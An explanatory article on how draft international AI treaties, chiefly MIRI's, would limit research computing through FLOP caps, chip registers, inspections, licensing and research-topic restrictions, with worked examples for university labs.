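# Research computing as a permitted tier in proposed AI treaties

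## What a research tier is and why treaty drafts need one

Since 2023, research institutes and campaign groups have published draft international agreements that would ban the training of AI systems above a set size. These groups fear that far more capable systems could escape human control or help people build weapons, and they want to hold development back until someone knows how to prevent that. Most of the drafts would still allow smaller-scale work. The research tier is the computing that such an agreement would let researchers use, subject to size limits and other conditions.

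A university group might want to train a small language model to study how it stores facts. Under a treaty of this type, the group would have to find out how large its training run may be, whether it must list its chips in an international register, who may inspect them, and how long the permission will last. The drafts differ a good deal on all of these points.

### Why the drafts count computation

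*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. The drafters worry about what a finished system could do, and they write that they would prefer a limit on abilities. They settle for a different rule because nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Waiting for test results also has a drawback, because once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

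Tests are also weak evidence of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, conceded in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals published since 2023, quotes the institute's statement.

A developer can work out how much computation a planned training run will use before it starts. That amount is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Critics such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker answer that these "laws" are regularities in past data and could stop holding. The objection is fair, and the case for counting computation rests partly on the alternatives being worse. Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody has a standard way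 to measure the quality of training data, that the design of an algorithm is hard to quantify, and that a model's parameter count (the number of internal values that training adjusts) is harder to monitor than computation and mostly rises with it anyway.

Anyone can copy code and data, but advanced chips are physical goods from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, lists the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. With so few factories to watch, treaty inspectors could in principle track each new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

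Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI linked only about 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for large and conspicuous buildings.

Some earlier rules already applied only above a certain amount of training computation. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports from developers who used more than 10^26. Both measures left developers free to train models of any size. The treaty drafts would prohibit training above a threshold, and most set that threshold far lower.

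### From chips to operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of connected chips. The two are easy to confuse in print, but they relate to each other as distance does to speed.

A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters. The definition in the MIRI draft covers fine-tuning, which means adapting a finished model to a new task. That matters for universities, where many groups only adapt models that companies have released.

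Chips differ in speed, so several drafts and studies convert them into a common measure. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, at about 990 trillion FLOP/s with numbers stored in 16 bits. A simple product links chips, time and total computation:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Scher and colleagues consider a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, a coarser format that doubles their speed, and that they reach half of their rated speed, a rate they call realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel, so each chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second and the 16 together about 1.6 × 10^16. The cluster would need about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

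Those two totals are the lower and upper limits in the MIRI draft. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, released at the end of 2024. That much training would take six years on the 16 chips. On the same assumptions, a developer with about 390 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

This arithmetic is why a treaty might limit computing speed as well as total operations. An inspector can count the chips in a room, but a finished model doesn't show how many operations went into it. If people outside the inspected facilities never have more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster, they can exceed a cap of 10^24 operations only by running a full cluster for two years or by linking clusters that the treaty requires them to keep separate.

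### Limit, register, inspection, revision

Any research tier needs a size limit, a register, inspections and a way to revise the limit. A draft can be lenient on one of these and strict on another, so a researcher can learn little about a draft from the size limit alone.

The size limit may apply to a training run, to a cluster or to both. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Many drafts prohibit training above a cap and set a monitored band beneath it, where a developer must give notice, seek approval or hold a licence. A researcher in the monitored band is still inside the research tier, but on much tighter terms than one below the band.

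A register records who holds chips and where. It might list the type, number and serial numbers of the chips at each site. A declared facility is a site that is listed in the register and open to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that describe enforcement in detail, and seven of them include a register of chip locations. A register's value depends on how complete it is, because an inspector who trusts it will not look for a cluster that its owner left off.

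Inspection then checks that the chips are where the register lists them and are being used as their owner declared. Seven of the same eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site suspected of a violation. Methods include tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, and rerunning part of a declared training run to see whether the result matches. Four of the eight would also require an authority's approval before training starts. This may be the most burdensome condition for a laboratory, because approval can delay an experiment and may require the group to show outsiders its code and data.

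A research tier includes a way to revise its limit because of algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that rate held, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a fixed limit would allow steadily more capable systems.

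The proposals differ in how they would update thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report that a 2023 treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revision as often as every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the governing states would have to agree to keep the change beyond thirty days.

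Frequent revision protects the purpose of the treaty but causes problems for researchers, because departments buy clusters to use for years. Scher and colleagues already mention that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents might have to come down to 8. A group that had bought 12 would then exceed the limit without having done anything new.

### Exempting research by size, by place or by purpose

An exemption by size covers any project below a set threshold, regardless of who runs it or why. It is the simplest kind of exemption to check, because inspectors only have to measure a project's size and no one has to decide what counts as research. Its weakness is that it treats harmless and worrying projects of the same size alike.

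An exemption by place permits larger work in a declared facility that is open to inspectors. The narrowest version would allow the most advanced training only in a single joint laboratory run by many states. Inspectors must make sure that no chips or finished models leave the site if they should stay there.

An exemption by purpose, or carve-out, permits work for specified uses even if the work is large-scale. The MIRI draft would let its technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of them above the cap. This kind of exemption matches most closely what people value in research, but it is the hardest to police because counting operations can't establish what a model is for. Someone has to read the code, look at the data and judge the model's purpose.

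Suppose a university hospital wants to train a model on scans and patient records, which would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty exempted only training runs below 10^24 FLOP, the project would be illegal. If it exempted a joint laboratory, the hospital could train the model there, as long as the laboratory had room and its governors agreed. A medical exemption would let the hospital train the model under supervision if an official accepted that it was a medical tool and not a general language model with medical knowledge. Real drafts combine these exemptions in different ways, which accounts for much of the disagreement between them.

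Many drafts exempt small-scale computing in general and do not name universities. The MIRI draft is typical: below its lower limit, any "entity" in a member state may train without oversight, and Scher and colleagues defend the limit on clusters by arguing that it would have little effect on hobbyists and consumers. Such a text gives a physics department the same rights as a start-up or a hobbyist. Much academic research is small enough to be exempt, but a university that wants to work at a larger scale gets no special allowance. The MIRI draft also separately restricts some work on AI algorithms at any scale, so staying below the computing limit does not exempt that work.

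### Who writes the drafts, and where governments stand

So far, private organisations and individuals have written the treaty drafts. MIRI and the Existential Risk Observatory are research nonprofits focused on the risk of human extinction. Miotti heads the campaign group ControlAI, and PauseAI, which proposed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, is a protest movement. Academics and policy institutes have also contributed, more often on how to verify an agreement than on what it should forbid. People who already favour strong controls have written most of the terms under which universities would work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

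As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed or joined an agreement that caps training computation. But leaders did discuss AI risk at the UN General Assembly in September, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Associated Press, 2026). Guterres also asked for work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the calls for pacing but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

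IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that seventeen Democratic US senators urged Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause in their development. At the summit that followed in Washington between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed only on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear even which incidents would justify using the channel.

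In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen, where Trump said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers the use of AI in war and doesn't limit how large a model anyone may train, so the question of a research tier is still left to the private drafters.

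People who propose AI treaties and their critics hold four main positions on research computing. Scher and colleagues would leave small training runs unrestricted for everyone, require approval and inspection for runs in a band above that, and ban anything larger. Other proposals set a higher cap and would let researchers train larger models once an authority has licensed them. A stricter camp would confine the most advanced work to one international facility or allow no exceptions at all. A fourth group would exempt research that serves an approved purpose, and critics who object to any limit on scientific computing hold a related view.

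## Free below a low limit, inspected above it

The case for the MIRI draft starts from the fact that nobody knows how much training computation would be enough to produce artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nor does anyone know how much would produce an AI that can do AI research by itself and so speed up later AI development. MIRI's post *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the world to a driver in fog who should brake because there is a cliff somewhere ahead, at an unknown distance.

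The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they could do. If the cap is too low, the world goes without some useful models and some researchers lose projects. If it is too high, the drafters think everyone could die. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI can outperform humans at every task. A reader who finds MIRI too gloomy can still accept that a risk of that size would justify losing a good deal of research.

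On its own, this reasoning would justify any limit, even a ban on all training. The drafters set their limits well above zero, based on experience with existing models. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous to them. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a little below what developers had used for near-frontier models by August 2025, and the drafters did not think those models were dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI still calls the choice a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts, and that secret progress afterwards will not make 10^22 FLOP enough.

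Scher and colleagues reject a milder alternative, having a regulator license larger runs, because they doubt the regulator would know what to look for. Nobody has a reliable way to make a very capable AI pursue the goals that people intend, so inspectors could count operations but couldn't certify that a new and more capable model was safe. This is probably the best argument for a flat cap, but it would be much weaker if safety testing became reliable.

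The draft also lets owners keep their chips and factories keep making them. Anyone may keep using models that exist when the agreement starts, including the 50 to 100 that, by the drafters' estimate, had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A biologist who uses an existing model to sort protein data would therefore see little change, though the rules could greatly affect groups that train their own models.

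### A laboratory with 16 chips

A university group that owns two servers with eight H100s each would not have to file a register entry or admit inspectors, and it could train any model up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. A run of that size would take the servers 7.3 days, so they could complete 50 in a year.

Much work on existing models would also fit under the limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. The group could adapt a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens before reaching 10^22 operations.

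The draft's definition of a "training run" narrows this freedom because it includes large hyperparameter searches, in which researchers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. Two hundred small experiments might then count as one run, and their total could pass 10^22 even if no single model came near it. The draft has no rule for deciding when a set of experiments is one search.

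The chip limit also applies to all the chips in one place, whichever research group owns them. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents that are located together, share connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work jointly on a task. One of the drafters' examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. If one group had two of these servers and another group in the building bought a third, the building would hold 24 chips and both groups would fall under the register, even if the servers were not connected.

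In a footnote, MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (2026) compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. That is fair for one lab, but a university with two such labs in a building would be over the limit. Universities are much more likely to reach the limit than individuals, very few of whom own that many chips.

Nearly all shared university machines would be over the limit. The draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters, which would include one that a university bought to simulate weather or galaxies. The drafters see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count the total computing speed of any chips that could train or run AI. Their technical body could apply lighter checks where AI work is unlikely, but the owner would still have to register the machine.

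All this assumes that the university's country has joined. The draft sets a presumption of denial for chip sales to countries outside the agreement. A university in one of those countries could still rent time on monitored chips in a member country, but the drafters mention ending that access as a possible further step.

### Registering 64 chips

Suppose instead that the university owns a cluster of 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at 2025 prices. Its government would have 120 days from the agreement's start to locate the cluster, enter it in the register and bring it into a declared facility. The entry would list the chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them. The government would have to send an updated register at least every 90 days.

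To move the chips, the university would need to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified that it was destroyed, and the university could not sell it for parts without permission. This would be a real change for a department that now swaps a failed card in an afternoon.

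The rule on moving chips refers to "any planned transfer of AI chips" and sets no minimum size. Read literally, it would apply to a single card that a student carries to another building. In the commentary, however, Scher and colleagues explain that they chose not to require formal tracking of every loose chip. Negotiators would have to decide whether to exempt such small transfers.

The cluster might also have to leave the campus. Under the drafters' plan, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are with added monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into larger secured centres, and their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely. The drafters do not think this too onerous, because cloud computing already works that way, and they suggest subsidised electricity as an incentive. The comparison is reasonable for a group that only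 submits jobs, but weaker for a hospital whose rules keep patient data on site or for students learning to run the hardware.

Under the draft, states should also avoid housing AI chips with other computing hardware, because mixed sites are harder to check. Many university centres mix the two. The drafters concede that separation isn't strictly necessary and that its inconvenience might outweigh its benefit.

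The 120-day deadline is stricter than the drafters' timetable for finding chips. Under that timetable, authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find clusters between 16 and 100, a range that includes the university's 64 chips. The university would probably be on the register long before then, since Scher and colleagues point out that governments can easily obtain records of academic purchases. A private owner hiding a cluster of the same size would be much harder to find.

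### Why a register alone would not hold the cap

Scher and colleagues give training times for clusters of several sizes, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their rated speed. Training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so 64 chips need a quarter of the time that 16 need. The table's figures for 64 chips and for 10^23 FLOP are scaled proportionally from theirs.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP (end of free training) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (cap on further training of existing models) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (cap on new models) |
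|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |

If a treaty required only registration, a university could exceed the training cap while every entry in the register remained correct. For example, someone at the university could run a single training job on the 64 chips without a break. By the first 90-day update, the job would have performed about 4.9 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the cap. It would pass the cap of 10^24 on day 183, just after the second update, and reach twice the cap by the end of the year. Inspectors comparing serial numbers with the register would still find every chip in its place.

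If the job were further training of an existing model, it would exceed the 10^23 cap after 18 days, long before the first update was due.

The draft treaty also requires continuous checks on what registered chips are doing. If those checks can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. This could significantly affect universities in the early years, because the drafters expect that, with present technology, chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better tools exist. Posting inspectors around the clock at every 64-chip cluster would be expensive, which helps explain why the drafters want small clusters moved into a few large centres.

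Unregistered clusters are not inspected, so the safeguard is their low speed. MIRI argues that a two-year run might be discovered, and that it would be unprecedented. The cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is much less protected, because a group could reach it in 73 days with 16 uninspected chips. The drafters justify the 16-chip limit by comparing it with 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not with 10^23.

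The university could not avoid the register by splitting its 64 chips into four clusters of 16, because the draft forbids owners from dividing or rotating chips for that purpose. A 2026 amendment in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

### Permission for a nine-day run

If the university wanted to use its 64 chips to train a new model for a regional language, at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the run would take about nine days. Because the run would fall in the monitored band, the government would first have to send the technical body a report with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. The technical body's staff could examine the data under supervision, at the facility or through a secure system, and could refuse the run if they did not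 get enough access. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, which the drafters intend to cover personal and medical information, among other things.

Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on site. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline for them and doesn't limit their grounds for refusing. A team in Brazil or Kenya would need both signatures, so a dispute between the United States and China could stop a project that involved neither country.

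Scher and colleagues propose this arrangement because they expect that neither power would trust an international body or the other's word, and that each would insist on seeing for itself. The draft makes the two countries the only initial members of its governing council, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned about declared runs. This is a plausible account of what the two governments would demand, but the arrangement leaves scientists in other countries with little say.

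An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was less strict on this point. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under its *Article IV*, the international agency has 30 days to respond to a declared run, and the run is approved if the agency does not respond. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, though a government may appeal against excessive delay. The agency also keeps what it learns about a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation. Its governing council has 15 seats, ten of which go to elected members from different regions.

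Under the November draft, approved runs must also use only model designs, training algorithms, ways of preparing data and other methods from a whitelist that the technical body maintains. MIRI expects the list to hold methods that existed before the agreement, so that using a newer one would be a sign of forbidden research. In effect, the monitored band would be open only to researchers who apply known methods. The language project could go ahead with a standard design, but a computer scientist could not test a new training algorithm at the same scale, even if the resulting model was certain to be weak.

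The team could make small changes during the run if the technical body had approved them in advance. The technical body could ask for copies of the model at any stage and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. It could also test the finished model, partly to check whether the thresholds were still right. If the university's model did surprisingly well for its size, that would be evidence for lowering the limits for everyone.

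The draft bans all new training above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimated that a run of that size would cost around a million dollars, so the ban begins at a scale that a large university or national science programme could pay for. The tighter cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training is aimed mainly at existing models. Many of their developers have published the parameters, and no treaty could recall every copy. Scher and colleagues think a treaty could still stop people from changing those models on a large scale.

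### Carve-outs without a procedure

A project above the cap could go ahead only under a carve-out. The draft's Article IV.4 lists carve-outs for medicine, driving and safety tests, as well as any other activity that the technical body's director-general considers safe. The technical body would oversee the larger runs. For work in the monitored band, a carve-out could create a presumption that the technical body will approve it.

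A university hospital that needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP for its model would have to persuade the director-general that the activity was safe, and either the United States or China could still veto the exception. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires a two-thirds vote of the council, or ten votes if all 15 members take part. This is more cumbersome, but no single country could block the hospital.

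Neither version explains how a researcher would apply, what evidence would show that a model was safe, or how long a decision would take. The November draft also doesn't specify whether a presumption of approval by the technical body would replace the written approval of the US and Chinese inspectors or apply in addition to it, so a medical researcher can't tell whether a carve-out in the monitored band would save any time.

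### Topics that small projects may not study

Article VIII of the draft restricts some research at any size. It covers work on training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs. It also covers ways of spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the thresholds. The restrictions extend to better AI chips and better ways of making them, so they would affect electrical engineering departments even if those departments never train a model.

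Scher and colleagues regret restricting research, which they write is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better methods would steadily reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Researchers could pursue controlled topics under monitoring and review. For banned topics, the prohibition would also cover funding, supervising, teaching and publishing. Each country would have an agency that penalises violations, receives reports of accidental discoveries and keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. US and Chinese officials could interview those researchers and place auditors in organisations that seem risky.

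The drafters think this may be feasible because the technical staff of the top AI companies number only about 5,000. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and this is the figure that matters for academic research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an unfinished version of the treaty, the lead author listed verification of the research ban among the plan's weak points.

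The November draft protects applied work. Research on medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials, climate models or robots for specific tasks is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Much science that uses AI falls well within this clause.

Research on AI itself is harder to classify. The university group that trains a small language model to find out how it stores facts has no trouble with the size limit. Its topic is not on the restricted list, but it isn't an application either. In an online answer to readers, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people who study the inner workings of existing models might learn enough about how intelligence works to invent more efficient algorithms. One official could object to the project on those grounds, while another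 might welcome it because understanding how models work is part of making them safe, and the drafters want the halt to give safety research time to succeed. The group could ask the technical body for a ruling before starting.

The draft's notes add to the uncertainty. The words "significantly" and "dramatically" in the article suggest that a method that saves 5 percent of training computation would be legal. But in the notes, Scher and colleagues set no such minimum and want the ban to cover any work that could lower the cost of training.

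The book version's *Article VIII* is broader and leaves less room for argument. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their abilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Its list includes training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, such as a logician's work on programs that reason by fixed rules. The November draft restricts that work only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence. The book version also has no clause that protects applied research. The November draft thus loosened the rules on research topics, though it tightened those on approval.

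### Sixteen chips or sixty-four

MIRI's figure for a safe unregistered cluster has changed. Scher put the limit at eight H100-equivalents in his August 2025 talk, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the same number in their answer to readers. They accept that too low a limit would hamper a few people in interesting projects, and note that nine H100s already cost at least $270,000. But the treaty text that goes with their book allows 16. According to a footnote to the book version's *Article II*, this is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, but is likely to stay safe "for some time yet".

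A commenter on MIRI's announcement of the November draft thought that a limit of 16 chips was still too low. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which by the commenter's arithmetic would take 16 chips 1,981 years. Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the commenter thought the limit could be higher. If an unregistered cluster should need about 50 years to match a frontier model, and methods become ten times as efficient, the limit comes out at about 64 chips.

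MIRI replied that developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of the chips and cuts 1,981 years to about 1,000. The larger difference, according to the reply, is in how much training each side wants to prevent. The commenter measured the time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the draft forbids anything above 10^24, which is 500 times less. With 64 unregistered chips, a group could reach the draft's cap in six months.

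The commenter's allowance for better methods, a tenfold gain in efficiency over fifty years, also looks small. The drafters assume that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, which would produce the same gain in about two years. The figure of 64 chips is defensible only if the research restrictions slow that progress a great deal.

Still, the commenter had a point, because the arithmetic doesn't explain why the cap should be as low as 10^24 when developers had already trained far larger models without disaster. MIRI replies that the safety record of past models is weak evidence about models trained with the same amount of computation and later methods, and it expected the agreement to take effect only after another year or two of progress. It also thought that the frontier models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they could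 not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. These are good reasons to set the cap below the frontier, but they don't show that it should be hundreds of times below. MIRI itself calls the number a best guess that negotiators should revisit.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably, and says it chose not to give this much weight. The drafters expect data centres to become quite difficult to find below 100 chips. If the limit were 64, inspectors would have fewer sites to find, and many university groups would never have to deal with them. If it were 16, most of the clusters between 16 and 64 that inspectors saw would be ones that their owners, including universities, had declared.

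The dispute over 16 chips therefore depends largely on the cap. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, the threshold PauseAI has proposed, 64 chips would have to run continuously for five years to reach it. That is longer than the two years the drafters accept for 16 chips under their own cap, and a university could keep a $2 million cluster on campus without an inspector.

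## Licensed research under a higher cap

PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still well below those in two other proposals, which would leave most research alone and license work closer to the frontier. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the MIRI draft. Developers would have to report a run because of its size only if it exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

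Much useful science needs far less computation than that. Aguirre gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about 1/100,000 of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-4. He expects that human scientists with such specialised tools could achieve most of what people hope to get from a superintelligence. Some cures would arrive later, which he considers a real drawback, but people could still choose to build more powerful systems once someone had worked out how to control them.

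A high cap also saves governments a lot of work, because few organisations own enough chips to come near 10^27 FLOP. Officials could start with the largest companies and leave almost every campus alone.

Aguirre wants the cap mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a limit on computation is a blunt tool and would probably not prevent AI capable of disrupting whole societies unless it were quite low. He would therefore add licences and legal liability for systems below the cap, with requirements that grow with a system's abilities.

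### Reports and remote permission

Under Aguirre's plan, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ran one at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, would report the totals to a regulator. Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at first, but later the chips would have to produce cryptographic proof of the figures.

A cluster able to reach 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The governor would receive readings from the hardware and requests for more computation, and could stop the work by withholding permission. It would not see the data or the model. A hospital with patient records would find this much easier to accept than the MIRI draft, which would require it to show inspectors all its training data.

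Aguirre's way of counting operations could still affect some very small laboratories, because the total for an adapted model includes everything that went into the original. If a group with 16 chips fine-tuned a published model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the finished model would be over the reporting level even if the group's own work took only an afternoon. A small model trained on text generated by a large model would also inherit the large model's total. But trial versions that researchers discard by their own judgement do not count, so two hundred small experiments would be less of a problem than under the MIRI draft.

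Licensing would depend on what a system can do as well as on its size. Aguirre asks whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he defines intelligence as expert-level performance at the system's best tasks. A developer could train a system strong in only one of these without permission. A university could therefore build something like AlphaFold, which is highly capable but narrow. If a system were strong in two, the developer would have to register with a national authority. If it were strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, as both general and intelligent, so a computer science department would have to register a similar project even if the training run were small.

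Developers of systems strong in all three respects would also be liable for harm even without proof of fault. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that the model used no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Nearly every university could show this with a credible estimate of the number of operations.

Aguirre's main provisions and appendices set no separate terms for universities. His rule on registering large runs in the United States refers to "companies", so it is unclear whether a university would have to comply. He does want the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives academics access to computing. But he would not exempt models with published parameters from safety rules, and he wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful ones. Those restrictions could apply to a research group that publishes its models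 so that others can check its work.

### Licences from 100 chips

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, first appeared in 2024. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and licensing for those below them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the terms of the April 2025 version, which caps training at 10^27 FLOP, the same as Aguirre's cap, and also requires a licence from 10^25 FLOP. The difference for universities is that clusters need a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, which is a tenth of Aguirre's level.

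A university with 300 chips would need a licence even if its researchers only trained small models. The plan also includes a register of chip locations, reports on computing use, on-site inspectors, and approval from an authority before licensed training starts. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. The national regulator could halt a training run, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company.

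Another licence covers changes that make an existing model more capable. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the gain in ability triggers the requirement, however few operations the change takes. This could matter more to academics than the rule on clusters, because a student who fine-tunes a published model to reason better is trying to produce such a gain. Koopmanschap and Barten list no policy for the plan that applies specifically to universities.

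Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan because it would send all frontier development through a single international body.

### Checks on chips and customers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would block training above a limit. The paper does not set a specific limit, but it mentions 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite. Koopmanschap and Barten later list that figure as the paper's cap. Raymond Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group may have had 10^25 FLOP in mind.

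Under these controls, every high-performance AI chip would get a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central registry would record its owner, location, declared purpose and any transfer. The proposal specifies no minimum number of chips, so a laboratory with one H100 would be in the registry. The burden on such a laboratory might be slight, because the manufacturer would make the first entry. Routine audits would cover places with high-risk chips, such as AI companies and large data centres.

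Researchers would face customer checks if they rented computing above a threshold that governments have yet to set. The cloud company would verify their identity, ask for documents about the project, and compare names with sanctions lists. Export officials could also put a university in a buyer class with a quota.

The proposed limits inside the hardware would be newer to most departments. Under offline licensing, which needs no internet connection, a chip receives a budget of operations. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down until an authority issues a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips through a software update within a year. They don't say how large the budget would be or how quickly the authority would have to renew it, both of which would matter to a group in the middle of an experiment.

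Another mechanism, model locking, encrypts a model's parameters during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but they could not release it or move it to unapproved machines until an oversight body supplied a key. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require locking only for large-scale or high-risk training, but they propose no exemption for academic users. Where locking applied, other universities could not rerun the model to check a result without official consent.

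### Audits without a fixed cap

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise a threshold, and any developer above it would have to submit to audits, but the treaty has no flat ban at any size. The institutes would test the model at intervals during development with access to its inner workings, and private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure development paused.

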